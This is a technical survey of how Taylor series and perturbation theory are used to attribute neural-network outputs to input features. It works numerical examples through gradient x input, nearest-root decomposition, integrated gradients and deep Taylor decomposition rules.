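# Power-series and perturbation expansions for explaining neural networks

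## Power series, perturbation theory and attribution

A power series expresses a function as a constant plus terms that contain the first, second and higher powers of the distance from a chosen point. Physicists and engineers use such series to replace a complicated function with a few simple terms that approximate it near that point. A trained neural network is also a function, whose inputs are the pixels of an image or the columns of a table and whose output is a score or a probability. Researchers use the terms of its series as one way to divide that output among the inputs. A term that contains only one input can be assigned entirely to that input, but a term that contains several describes their joint effect, and the series does not determine how to divide it among them.

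The attribution problem is to divide a model's output among its input features, giving each a score meant to measure how much it contributed. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) describe the standard solution for linear models in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. If f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, feature i contributes βᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), where x̃ is a baseline, a reference input that represents absent features and is often all zeros. These scores add up to f(x) − f(x̃), a property called completeness or conservation. When features are multiplied, as in f = 3x₁x₂, the effect of changing x₁ depends on x₂, so measuring the influence of x₁ requires fixing x₂ or averaging over it. Completeness alone does not determine the scores. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that giving every pixel an equal share satisfies it,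 and so does assigning the whole output to the first pixel.

### The Taylor series

The series in question is nearly always the Taylor series, whose coefficients come from derivatives. For a function g of one variable it runs

g(a + h) = g(a) + g′(a)h + ½g″(a)h² + ⅙g‴(a)h³ + …

Here a is the expansion point, where we take all the derivatives, and h is the distance from a to the point where we want the function's value. The term with hᵏ has order k, and its coefficient is the k-th derivative at a divided by k!. Truncation means stopping at some order, and the remainder is the part of the function that this leaves out. Truncation at first order gives the tangent line.

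Adding terms to a power series does not always improve the approximation. The series of ln(1 + h) at h = 0 is h − h²/2 + h³/3 − h⁴/4 + …. At h = 0.5, the first four truncations are 0.5, 0.375, 0.417 and 0.401, which approach the true value of 0.405. At h = 2, they are 2, 0, 2.67 and −1.33, while the true value is 1.10, and the error keeps growing with further terms. For some smooth functions, adding terms never helps. The function e^(−1/h²), with the value 0 at h = 0, is positive everywhere else, but all its derivatives at h = 0 are zero, so every term of its series there is zero.

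With several inputs, h becomes a list of differences h₁, …, hₙ, one for each feature, and the terms contain products of them. Up to second order,

f(a + h) = f(a) + Σᵢ ∂ᵢf(a)hᵢ + ½ Σᵢ ∂ᵢ²f(a)hᵢ² + Σ_{i<j} ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf(a)hᵢhⱼ + remainder,

where ∂ᵢ stands for the derivative with respect to feature i. The first derivatives together form the gradient, and the table of all second derivatives is the Hessian. The factor ½ drops out of the last sum because each pair of features occurs twice in the Hessian. Folland, in *Higher-Order Derivatives and Taylor's Formula in Several Variables*, derives the formula by following f along the straight line from a to a + h, which brings the problem back to one variable.

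The order (or degree) of a term is the total power of the differences in it, so h₁h₂² has order 3. Its interaction size is the number of distinct features in it, so h₁h₂² has interaction size 2. Many papers also use "order" for the interaction size, so a reader comparing papers has to check which is meant.

How large can the remainder be? If no derivative of order k + 1 exceeds M in absolute value between the two points, Folland bounds the remainder after order k by

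M/(k + 1)! · (|h₁| + … + |hₙ|)ᵏ⁺¹.

The bracket adds up the changes in all the features, so a change that is tiny in each pixel can be a large step for the image as a whole. Without a bound of this kind, one has to compute the missing terms to know the error of a truncated series, as Bernstein (2023) notes in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, a thesis on how far one can change a network's weights during training before the approximation fails. A useful bound has to be reasonably tight and take much less computation than the terms it replaces.

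### One function, two expansions

For a given function, expansion point and order, there is no choice about the terms: only one polynomial of degree k or less agrees with the function to order k. The choice lies in the expansion point, and a small example is enough to show how much depends on it. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂²

at the input x = (1, 2), where f = 2 + 4 = 6. At the expansion point (0, 0) the differences are the inputs themselves, and the polynomial is already its own Taylor series. Order 1 contributes 2, order 2 contributes nothing and order 3 contributes 4. Truncation at first order thus loses 4 of the 6. Folland's bound for this loss is 18, because the second derivatives reach at most 4 on the way and the differences add up to 3.

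We now take the derivatives at the input, (1, 2), and use the series to predict the output at (0, 0). The differences are −1 and −2. The gradient at (1, 2) is (6, 4), so the first-order terms give −6 − 8 = −14. At second order, the mixed derivative is 4 and contributes 4 · (−1) · (−2) = 8, while the second derivative in x₂ is 2 and contributes ½ · 2 · 4 = 4, for a total of 12. The third-order term is −4. Adding these terms to the output at (1, 2), which is 6, gives 6 − 14 + 12 − 4 = 0, the correct output at (0, 0).

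| Order | Expansion at (0, 0), value at (1, 2) | Expansion at (1, 2), value at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | −14 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | −4 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 |

Both expansions are exact and account for the same difference of 6 between the two outputs. The first-, second- and third-order terms are 2, 0 and 4 from the origin, and 14, −12 and 4 from the input, with signs reversed so that they also sum to 6. A first-order explanation would therefore give a total of 2 from the origin and 14 from the input. The input x₂ contributes nothing to the first total but 8 to the second. This is because x₁ is zero at the origin, so changing x₂ alone has no effect there, while at the input x₁ is nonzero and the output rises with x₂ at a rate of 4. The "second-order" part of an output is therefore defined only relative to an expansion point.

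An expansion to third order is easy to write out for two inputs, but the number of terms grows quickly as inputs are added. A network with n inputs has C(n + k − 1, k) possible terms of order k, or about nᵏ/k! when n is much larger than k. A 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs, which give 784 first-order terms, 307,720 second-order terms and about 80.6 million third-order terms. Almost all the higher-order terms involve more than one pixel. Montavon and colleagues say they keep only the first-order terms because terms shared by several pixels are harder to redistribute. This is a reason of convenience, and the discarded terms could still be large.

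### Perturbation theory, and what explanations take from it

In physics, power series are the working tool of perturbation theory. One begins with a problem that has an exact solution, treats the real problem as a slightly disturbed version of it, and writes the unknown quantity A in powers of a small number ε that measures the disturbance:

A = A₀ + εA₁ + ε²A₂ + …

A₀ solves the simple problem, and the later terms correct that solution. Lagrange and Laplace developed the method for planetary orbits. A planet alone with the Sun moves in an exact ellipse, and the other planets disturb that ellipse only slightly because their masses are small compared with the Sun's. Quantum physicists treat an atom in a weak field the same way, and the expansion for waves scattering off a weak obstacle is called the Born series.

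Finding the positive solution of x² + εx − 1 = 0 shows the steps. The solvable case is ε = 0, where x = 1. For other values of ε, we substitute x = 1 + aε + bε² + … into the equation and collect the powers of ε. The terms in ε give 2a + 1 = 0, so a = −½. The terms in ε² give 2b + a² + a = 0, so b = ⅛. For ε = 0.1, the expansion up to ε² gives 1 − 0.05 + 0.00125 = 0.95125, which agrees with the exact solution to five decimals. For ε = 10, the same formula gives 8.5, but the exact solution is about 0.099.

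Explanation methods sort terms by order, as perturbation theory does. For instance, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) separates first-order, second-order and higher-order terms, and within the higher orders it separates independent terms, which involve one feature each, from interactive terms, which involve several. But explanation methods often lack a small quantity to expand in. When the baseline is a black image and the input is a photograph, many of the pixel differences are nearly as large as possible, so the explanation is closer to the case ε = 10 than to ε = 0.1. Often the methods also lack a solvable starting case, because the network is no simpler at its baseline than at any other input.

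The aims also differ. A physicist uses the series to find an unknown answer, whereas someone explaining a network already has f(x) from running it and wants to break it into parts. Checking that the total is accurate is therefore a weak test of the explanation. In the running example, the series gives the correct total from both expansion points, but a first-order contribution of 14, mostly cancelled by a second-order contribution of −12, is hard to accept as an explanation of an output of 6. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, are suitably cautious in describing the power-series analysis of networks as a concept related to perturbation theory.

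In the same passage, they mention a popular family of attribution methods that perturb the input. The term "perturbation-based" can be confusing here, because these methods usually don't involve a series. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, defines them as methods that remove, alter or mask features and observe how the output changes. Its examples include LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods. It distinguishes them from backpropagation-based methods, which use forward and backward passes through the network and often gradients. In the running example, one would replace x₂ with 0 and see the output fall from 6 to 2, without taking a derivative.

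Perturbation methods can also make large changes to the input. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) states that the modified inputs differ substantially from the training data. It also found that the model's output probabilities are typically miscalibrated under commonly used perturbations, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are no longer right 80% of the time. Large changes are a problem for truncated series too, because a series may approximate the network poorly far from its expansion point. Masking avoids this approximation error by using the network's true output, but that output may mean little for the modified input.

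### From wage gaps to image classifiers

The use of a Taylor series for attribution came to machine learning by way of labour economics. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca, and independently Alan Blinder, published a method for splitting the difference in average earnings between two groups. Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016) describe it in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*. One fits a separate linear regression for each group, say M and F, and obtains coefficients β_M and β_F. With x̄ for a group's average characteristics, such as schooling and experience, the gap is

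x̄_F · (β_M − β_F) + β_M · (x̄_M − x̄_F).

The first product is the unexplained part, which economists examine for signs of discrimination. The second is the explained part, due to differences in the groups' characteristics. Each of its terms is again the linear attribution βᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), with the average member of group F as the baseline.

Many economic models, such as models of a yes-or-no choice, are nonlinear. Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, showed that Oaxaca's formula is a first-order Taylor expansion and therefore extends to nonlinear models. The expansion assigns each characteristic a derivative times a difference. In a nonlinear model it also leaves a remainder, which disappears only if one chooses the basis of the decomposition ad hoc or makes the decomposition true by definition.

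Two years later the same construction appeared in image recognition. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, considered classifiers whose output is positive when an object is present and negative when it is absent. They wanted each pixel's contribution relative to the state of greatest uncertainty, where the output is zero. So they proposed to expand at a root point, an expansion point at which the function is zero and no constant term is left over:

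f(x) ≈ Σᵢ ∂ᵢf(x₀)(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), with f(x₀) = 0.

They also asked that x₀ lie close to x to keep the higher-order terms small, which partly restores the small quantity that perturbation theory requires. Montavon and colleagues trace the idea back to Bazen and Joutard, and through them to Oaxaca. They illustrate it with a photograph of a building, for which a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky untouched.

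In economics, Bazen and colleagues removed the remainder by replacing the derivative at a single point with its average along the straight line between the two groups' means. The contribution of each characteristic is then the difference in its mean times its average derivative. They note that a textbook by Cameron and Trivedi had given this average in 2003 as one way to calculate marginal effects. The method has the same form as integrated gradients, the attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed for deep networks in 2017. For the running example, it yields scores that add up to exactly 6, but it merges all the orders into one number per feature, so the scores no longer show the separate contributions of 2, 0 and 4.

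## Expanding the whole network at one point, and the size of the error

The simplest power-series explanation treats the network as a single function f, expands it at one point x̃ and keeps only the constant and the first-order terms:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂ᵢf(x̃)(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

Each first-order term is the score of one feature. The scores leave out the remainder and the constant f(x̃), which is zero if x̃ is a root point. For a given x̃, the scores take little computation because one backward pass yields the whole gradient.

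### Three maps from one formula

Several familiar attribution maps are versions of this formula. They differ only in where one takes the derivative and what one multiplies it by.

Gradient × input gives feature i the score ∂ᵢf(x)·xᵢ, with the derivative taken at the input x. This is equivalent to expanding f to first order around x and predicting the output for an all-zero baseline, f(0) ≈ f(x) − Σᵢ ∂ᵢf(x)xᵢ, which rearranges to f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σᵢ ∂ᵢf(x)xᵢ. The two sides are equal for a linear model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves more generally that, for smooth models, any attribution method that is complete, linear in the model and meets a further sensitivity condition equals gradient × input plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear.

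Sensitivity analysis scores each feature by its squared derivative, (∂ᵢf(x))². Montavon and colleagues derive it by placing the expansion point a tiny step away from x, in the direction in which f falls fastest: ξ = x − δ∇f(x), where ∇f is the gradient and δ is small. The difference x − ξ is then δ times the gradient, so

f(x) ≈ f(ξ) + δ Σᵢ (∂ᵢf(x))².

Because δ is tiny, the constant f(ξ) accounts for nearly all of the output, and the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. They show which pixels would change the output most if altered slightly, not which pixels produced it.

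Nearest-root Taylor decomposition places x̃ at the root closest to x, so x − x̃ is the smallest change that accounts for the whole output. For a smooth function, the gradient at x̃ is parallel to x − x̃, since otherwise a nearby point on the surface f = 0 would be closer to x. Each score is the product of matching components of these two vectors, which have the same sign, so no score is negative.

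The function f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂² from the previous section shows how far the maps can disagree at the input (1, 2). It factors into x₁(2 + x₂²), which is zero only where x₁ = 0, so the nearest root is (0, 2).

| Map | Derivative at | Multiplied by | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion at the zero baseline | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 6 | 8 | 14 |
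| Sensitivity analysis | (1, 2) | the gradient, (6, 4) | 36 | 16 | no meaning |
| Nearest root | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The nearest-root scores add up to the correct output of 6 because only x₁ changes between the root and x, and f is linear in x₁. But x₂ scores zero, even though setting it to zero would reduce the output from 6 to 2. A feature with the same value at x and at the root always scores zero, however much the output depends on it.

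### The handwritten-digit experiment

Montavon and colleagues tried sensitivity analysis and the nearest-root map on a task where one knows which pixels matter. Each image measured 28 × 56 pixels and contained a distractor, a handwritten digit between 4 and 9 from the MNIST collection. They trained a network to output 100 if a digit from 0 to 3 stood next to it, and 0 otherwise. The network added up 400 ReLU units:

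f(x) = Σⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Here wⱼ is the weight vector of unit j, and bⱼ is its bias. They kept every bias at zero or below during training, which guarantees that x = 0 is a root. Pixel values ranged from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, so this root is a uniform dark gray. For the nearest-root map, they searched for the closest point where the output fell below a tenth of f(x), rather than for an exact root.

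In both maps, most of the score fell on the digit the network had to detect. Sensitivity analysis produced uneven maps, with very strong scores at some points and a considerable amount at the image border, where there is no information. The nearest-root scores were more selective and mostly positive, but they added up to far less than the output. On a second network with two layers of this kind, both maps were noisy and incomplete, and the nearest-root scores again added up to much less than the output. For two large image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the search for a root required too much computation to run.

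The formula for the one-layer network explains the loss. The graph of each unit bends only upwards, so the graph of their sum does too. A tangent to such a function never lies above it, so a first-order expansion never overestimates the output. For example, the function f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) has two units and one input, and its output at x = 3 is 3. At the expansion point x̃ = 1.3, the output is 0.3, a tenth of that. Only the first unit is active there, so the slope is 1 and the score is 1 × (3 − 1.3) = 1.7. The score is 1.3 less than the output at x. The constant term accounts for 0.3 of this difference and the remainder for 1, because the second unit contributes to the output at x but not to the gradient at x̃. The function has a kink at the exact root, x = 1, and therefore no derivative there, which is a good reason to choose an expansion point short of the root.

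Gradient × input has the opposite error in this network. The slope at x = 3 is 2, so the score is 6, but the output is only 3. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − Σ bⱼ, summed over the active units. The biases are negative or zero, so the total is too large unless every active unit has zero bias.

### Linear regions

Deeper ReLU networks are also piecewise linear. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, define the linear region of x as the set of points that have the same gradient as x and can be reached from x without passing through a different gradient. Inside a region, every second derivative is zero and the first-order expansion is exact. At the edge, a neuron switches on or off and the gradient jumps. If the expansion point lies outside the region of x, the error is unbounded, because the gradient there may be quite different from the gradient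 at x.

Adding higher-order terms does not help for a ReLU network, since they are zero wherever they exist. The features can still interact. For inputs of 0 or 1, the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the output is entirely a joint effect. Yet its mixed derivative is zero everywhere except on the kink. The series at (0, 0) predicts 0 for every input, and the series at (1, 1) predicts −1 for (0, 0), where the true output is 0. The interactions in a ReLU network depend on the positions of its kinks, and derivatives at a single point contain no information about those positions.

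If a neuron's value before activation is h, and h moves towards zero at the rate ḣ along a line, the neuron reaches its kink after a distance of |h|/|ḣ|. The expansion is exact up to the smallest such distance over all neurons. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) gives this formula for changes to a network's weights, and it also holds for changes to the input. With many neurons, at least one is usually close to its kink.

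According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), the maximum number of regions typically grows polynomially with the width of the network and exponentially with the number of layers and inputs. Regions may be less crowded around real data than this maximum suggests. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites a finding by Humayun and colleagues that regions move away from the data points late in training and gather near the decision boundary. Neighbouring regions can also have similar gradients, in which case a first-order prediction stays fairly accurate across many edges. The prediction is guaranteed only up to the first edge, and how fast the error grows beyond it has to be measured.

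A region can also be very long in one direction and thin in all others. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the value in every neuron by the same number and switches none of them on or off. The whole line from the origin to x then lies in one region, and gradient × input reproduces the output exactly. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, asked whether something similar is true of language models, many of which also have layers without biases. For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, multiplying the ordinary derivatives by the input did not reproduce the output, because attention, normalization and the activations are nonlinear in other ways. When Golden held the nonlinear factors constant during differentiation, the product matched the output with a relative error of about one in a million. The resulting matrix is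 no longer the derivative of the network, so it reproduces the output at one input but does not predict how the output changes when that input changes.

### Smooth activations and the radius of convergence

Anyone who wants second-order terms from a ReLU network has to replace the ReLU with something smooth. The usual choice is softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which approaches max(0, z) as β grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that the gradient of the softplus network also approaches that of the ReLU network at almost every input. First-order scores therefore survive the substitution if β is large enough. Higher-order terms behave differently, as the series of softplus at z = 0 shows:

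(ln 2)/β + z/2 + βz²/8 − β³z⁴/192 + …

This series converges to the true value only within a limited distance of the expansion point, called the radius of convergence. The radius equals the distance to the nearest singularity, a real or complex point where the function has no Taylor series. The series of ln(1 + h) in the previous section failed at h = 2 because the function is singular at h = −1, a distance of 1 from the expansion point. Softplus has no singularity on the real line, but it has one at z = iπ/β, where e^(βz) = e^(iπ) = −1 and the expression contains the logarithm of zero. The radius is therefore π/β.

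With β = 1, the series works well at z = 1, where the terms up to z² give 1.318 and the true value is 1.313. At z = 4, beyond the radius, stopping at z², z⁴, z⁶ and z⁸ gives 4.69, 3.36, 4.78 and 3.06, while the true value is 4.02. A larger β makes the softplus more like a ReLU but shortens this range:

| β | Largest gap to ReLU, (ln 2)/β | Radius at z = 0, π/β | Second derivative at z = 0, β/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
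| 1 | 0.69 | 3.14 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.314 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 0.0314 | 25 |

No choice of β avoids the trade-off. The slope has to rise from 0 to 1 across the bend, so the area under the second derivative is always 1, and a narrower bend gives that derivative a higher peak. The size of a second-order term therefore depends partly on β, a parameter that the person explaining the network adds and chooses.

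Moving the expansion point away from the bend extends the range only slightly. The distance from z₀ to the nearest singularity is √(z₀² + π²/β²), slightly more than the distance |z₀| to the bend. *Finite size effects in the correlation structure of stochastic neural networks* (2013) found the same growth numerically for the sigmoid, which is the derivative of softplus. As β increases, this distance shrinks towards |z₀|, the range for the original ReLU.

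Sao compares the convergence limits of other activations by the position of their singularities. At zero, tanh has a radius of convergence of π/2, half that of softplus with β = 1. Exact GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, has no singularities, so its series converges everywhere. The common tanh approximation of GELU does have singularities, although its graph is nearly identical to that of exact GELU.

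The Taylor series of exact GELU at zero converges for every input, but its large terms limit its usefulness. At z = 4, GELU is very nearly 4, while the order-14 term has a size of about 179, which later terms have to cancel. *Neural Network Perturbation Theory and its Application to the Born Series* (Kaspschak and Meißner, 2020) uses GELU because a Taylor expansion needs derivatives of every order. The paper describes GELU's high-order derivatives as highly unstable, close to zero for most inputs and enormous in a small range.

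These limits apply to single neurons. Along a given direction, the series of a whole network generally converges no further than that of its most restrictive neuron. A final softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, adds its own singularities. For two classes whose scores differ by d, Sao obtains a radius of convergence of √(d² + π²)/r, where r is the rate at which the difference changes along that direction, assumed constant. Expanding the class score instead of the probability avoids this restriction.

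### How far first-order predictions hold in current networks

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far an image can be changed before first-order predictions become inaccurate. They tested seven trained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. They changed each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by increasing amounts in 2,048 random directions, and compared the true change in the encoder's output with the change predicted from its derivatives. They recorded the size of the image change at which the average squared length of the output change was off by more than about 10%, or the average cosine between the true and predicted changes fell below 0.9.

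The median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 gray levels, depending on the encoder. One gray level is a typical change of one step per pixel on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Rounding an image to whole steps changes it by about 0.29 gray levels, so for most of these encoders the linear prediction fails for changes smaller than the rounding error of the image file. The distance is even shorter in the direction to which the encoder is most sensitive. For four of the seven encoders, the median in that direction was at or below 0.0066 gray levels, the smallest change tested. At about one gray level in that direction, the output had moved less than a fifth as far as predicted.

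The short range comes largely from training. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, had a median range of 13.2 gray levels with random weights and 0.12 after training. A vision transformer's median range fell from 6.9 to 0.16. A smaller network had a range about three times as long when trained on randomly shuffled labels as when trained on the true ones. Adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in the input, did not extend the range.

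Gradient × input, by comparison, extrapolates from a photograph to a black image, a distance on the order of a hundred gray levels. This is hundreds to thousands of times the range in which the encoders' derivatives accurately predict their outputs. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark on vision transformers and convolutional networks, the method scored between −0.037 and 0.058 on faithfulness correlation, which compares the scores of features with how much replacing those features changes the output. One would expect values this close to zero if the derivatives at x are poor predictors of the output for distant inputs, although the unnatural images that such tests create may also contribute.

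Szymkowiak and colleagues also examined DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. It expands the classifier to first order, steps to the nearest class boundary of this linear version, and repeats. If f is the difference between two class scores, DeepFool is searching for the nearest root of f. The first step would always reach the boundary if the expansion were accurate, but it changed the class in only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier, even though its median size was just 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels. The difference in scores did move by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, so the prediction was too large but not useless. The score used by ODIN, a detector of unfamiliar images, moved by 31% to 64% of the predicted amount, but in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images. A gradient can thus predict the direction of an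 effect well while misjudging its size, which is what an attribution score is supposed to measure.

The tiny steps are themselves a problem for the nearest-root map. In a real classifier, the nearest root is more likely to be an adversarial perturbation than the blurred building of the earlier example. An adversarial perturbation is an invisible change to the image that alters the output, and in that case the difference x − x̃ contains no information about the building. Sixt and Landgraf give this as one reason not to expand a whole network at a root, along with noisy gradients and the difficulty of finding the root. Montavon and colleagues instead used a separate small expansion for each neuron.

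*Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's output and gradient for a prompt with 50 worked examples to predict its output for other prompts with 50 examples. The numbers that represent the prompt inside the model differed by 15% to 40%. For three models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, the average squared relative error was 0.06% to 1.4%, so the typical error was about 2% to 12% of the output. Because this error is relative to the output and not to the change in output, predicting no change at all would also do well if two prompts led to similar outputs. The result supports using the gradient to choose examples for a prompt, which was its purpose, but it does not show that the first-order terms account for the difference between two outputs.

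### Integrated gradients: averaging instead of truncating

Integrated gradients avoids the remainder in the same way as the wage decomposition of Bazen and colleagues, by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x̃ to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x̃ + t(x − x̃)) dt.

The proof of completeness is short. Let g(t) = f(x̃ + t(x − x̃)) be the output at the fraction t of the way. By the chain rule, its slope is g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) ∂ᵢf(x̃ + t(x − x̃)). Adding up the scores of all the features therefore gives

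Σᵢ IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ g′(t) dt = g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x̃).

The proof does not require x to be near the baseline, and there is no remainder. In the running example, with a baseline of (0, 0), the line is (t, 2t). The derivatives along it are 2 + 4t² and 4t², with averages of 10/3 and 4/3. Multiplying these averages by the differences of 1 and 2 gives scores of 10/3 and 8/3, which add up to 6. Both scores include a share of the product term, and the size of each share depends on the averaging.

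Kinks do not affect the integral if the line only crosses them, because a few isolated points contribute nothing to it. The method fails if the line runs along a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂), whose derivatives do not exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is constant along the line from the origin to the input, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input.

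In practice, one approximates the integral with a finite sum. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the computed scores and the difference in outputs equals the error of this approximation. The gap is a convenient check because it is easy to calculate, but errors of opposite sign in different features' scores cancel in the sum.

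The number of points needed varies widely. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applied a related path method to 1,012 images and found a gap below 1% of the difference in outputs with as few as eight steps. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that integrated gradients typically takes steps longer than the range in which an encoder follows its derivatives. Both findings can hold because overestimates on some steps can offset underestimates on others. Language models need more points. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that about 500 steps were enough for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but used 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for most of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five.

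Using more points makes the integral more accurate, but it doesn't make the inputs along the line more realistic. A half-faded photograph is still recognizable, but if the numbers that represent a sentence are scaled down towards zero, they no longer correspond to any text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that a language model's gradients are especially large near the zero baseline, so the most unnatural part of the line dominates the average. In its example, integrated gradients assigned disproportionately high scores to the early words of the prompt and obscured "Columbia", the word that determined the prediction.

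## Deep Taylor decomposition: one small expansion per neuron

Integrated gradients avoids the remainder by averaging the gradient along a line, and deep Taylor decomposition avoids it by applying the first-order expansion to one neuron at a time. Montavon and colleagues proposed working neuron by neuron because a useful root of the whole network is hard to find.

Finding a root is easy for a single ReLU neuron. The neuron outputs max(0, w·x + b), so its output reaches zero at the flat surface w·x + b = 0, and a few lines of algebra give a point on that surface. The neuron is linear between the surface and the input, so its first-order expansion has no remainder. Montavon and colleagues also expect the output to be easier to divide in small steps, because the neurons of a trained network tend to detect particular features at particular places. A step near the output then divides the score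 among a few detected features, and the last step divides it among a few neighbouring pixels.

### The backward pass

The method first runs the network on the input as usual and gives the output neuron a relevance equal to the output f(x). It then moves back one layer at a time. Let Rⱼ be the relevance of neuron j, and let xᵢ be the activation of neuron i in the layer below, or the value of pixel i if that layer is the input. One treats Rⱼ as a function of the xᵢ, chooses a root x̃ of that function and expands to first order:

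Rᵢⱼ = ∂ᵢRⱼ(x̃)(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

Each neuron j has its own root. Rᵢⱼ is the part of Rⱼ that passes down to i, and summing Rᵢⱼ over all neurons j gives the relevance Rᵢ. If none of the expansions leaves a remainder, every layer has the same total relevance and the pixel scores add up to f(x).

In the one-layer network of the digit experiment, the output is the sum of the hidden units hⱼ = max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ). The first step expands this sum over the hidden units. ReLU units cannot be negative, so the sum has only one root, where every unit is zero. The derivative with respect to each unit is 1, so each unit's relevance is its own activation, Rⱼ = hⱼ. The second step expands each hⱼ over the pixels.

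Using a separate root for each neuron can change the scores even when there is only one input. For f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) at x = 3, expanding the whole function gave a score of 1.7, because the second unit was off at the expansion point. Deep Taylor decomposition expands the first unit at its root, x = 1, and the second at x = 2, using the slope on the active side of each kink. The scores are 2 and 1, which add up to the output of 3.

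### Three choices of root

A neuron with several inputs has infinitely many roots, and the choice among them determines how it divides its relevance. In the supplement to their paper, Montavon and colleagues derive all their rules from one formula. Start at the input x of an active neuron and move in some direction v until the neuron switches off, at x̃ = x − tv. Substituting this point into w·x̃ + b = 0 gives t = (w·x + b)/(w·v), which equals Rⱼ/(w·v) because the neuron's relevance is its activation. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ and the difference xᵢ − x̃ᵢ is tvᵢ, so

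Rᵢⱼ = Rⱼ · wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ.

The fractions add up to 1 for any direction v along which the neuron's value changes, so conservation does not determine which direction to use. Montavon and colleagues choose the direction based on the values the inputs can take.

If the inputs can be any real numbers, deep Taylor decomposition uses the nearest root. The shortest path to the surface is along the weight vector, so v = w. The resulting rule, called the w²-rule, gives each input a share proportional to wᵢ².

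Activations from a ReLU layer cannot be negative, so the nearest root may lie outside the allowed range. For such inputs, Montavon and colleagues shrink only the inputs with positive weights towards zero, so vᵢ = xᵢ where wᵢ is positive and 0 elsewhere. This gives the z⁺-rule, in which the shares are proportional to xᵢwᵢ⁺, where wᵢ⁺ = max(0, wᵢ).

Pixels have a lowest value l and a highest value h. The z^B-rule, named after the box of allowed values, reduces the neuron's activation by moving each pixel towards l if its weight is positive and towards h if its weight is negative. The shares are proportional to xᵢwᵢ − lwᵢ⁺ − hwᵢ⁻, where wᵢ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise.

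A neuron with inputs x = (1, 2), weights w = (2, −0.5) and no bias has activation 2 − 1 = 1, so each input's share is also its score.

| Rule | Direction v | Root | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (2, −0.5) | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| z⁺ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| z^B, bounds 0 and 3 | (1, −1) | (0.6, 2.4) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gradient × input | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |

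The input x₂ lowers the activation, but only gradient × input gives it a negative score. The w²-rule gives x₂ a positive share, 6% of the relevance, which depends only on the weights and would be the same if x₂ were zero. The z⁺-rule gives no relevance to inputs with negative weights.

The positive share under the z^B-rule has a different meaning. At the root, x₂ is 2.4 instead of 2, so it scores 0.2 because it could have been higher and would then have inhibited the neuron more. The score depends on the upper bound. With a bound of 2, x₂ receives nothing, and with a bound of 10 it receives two thirds of the relevance. Pixels have natural bounds, but for many other kinds of data the user has to choose them.

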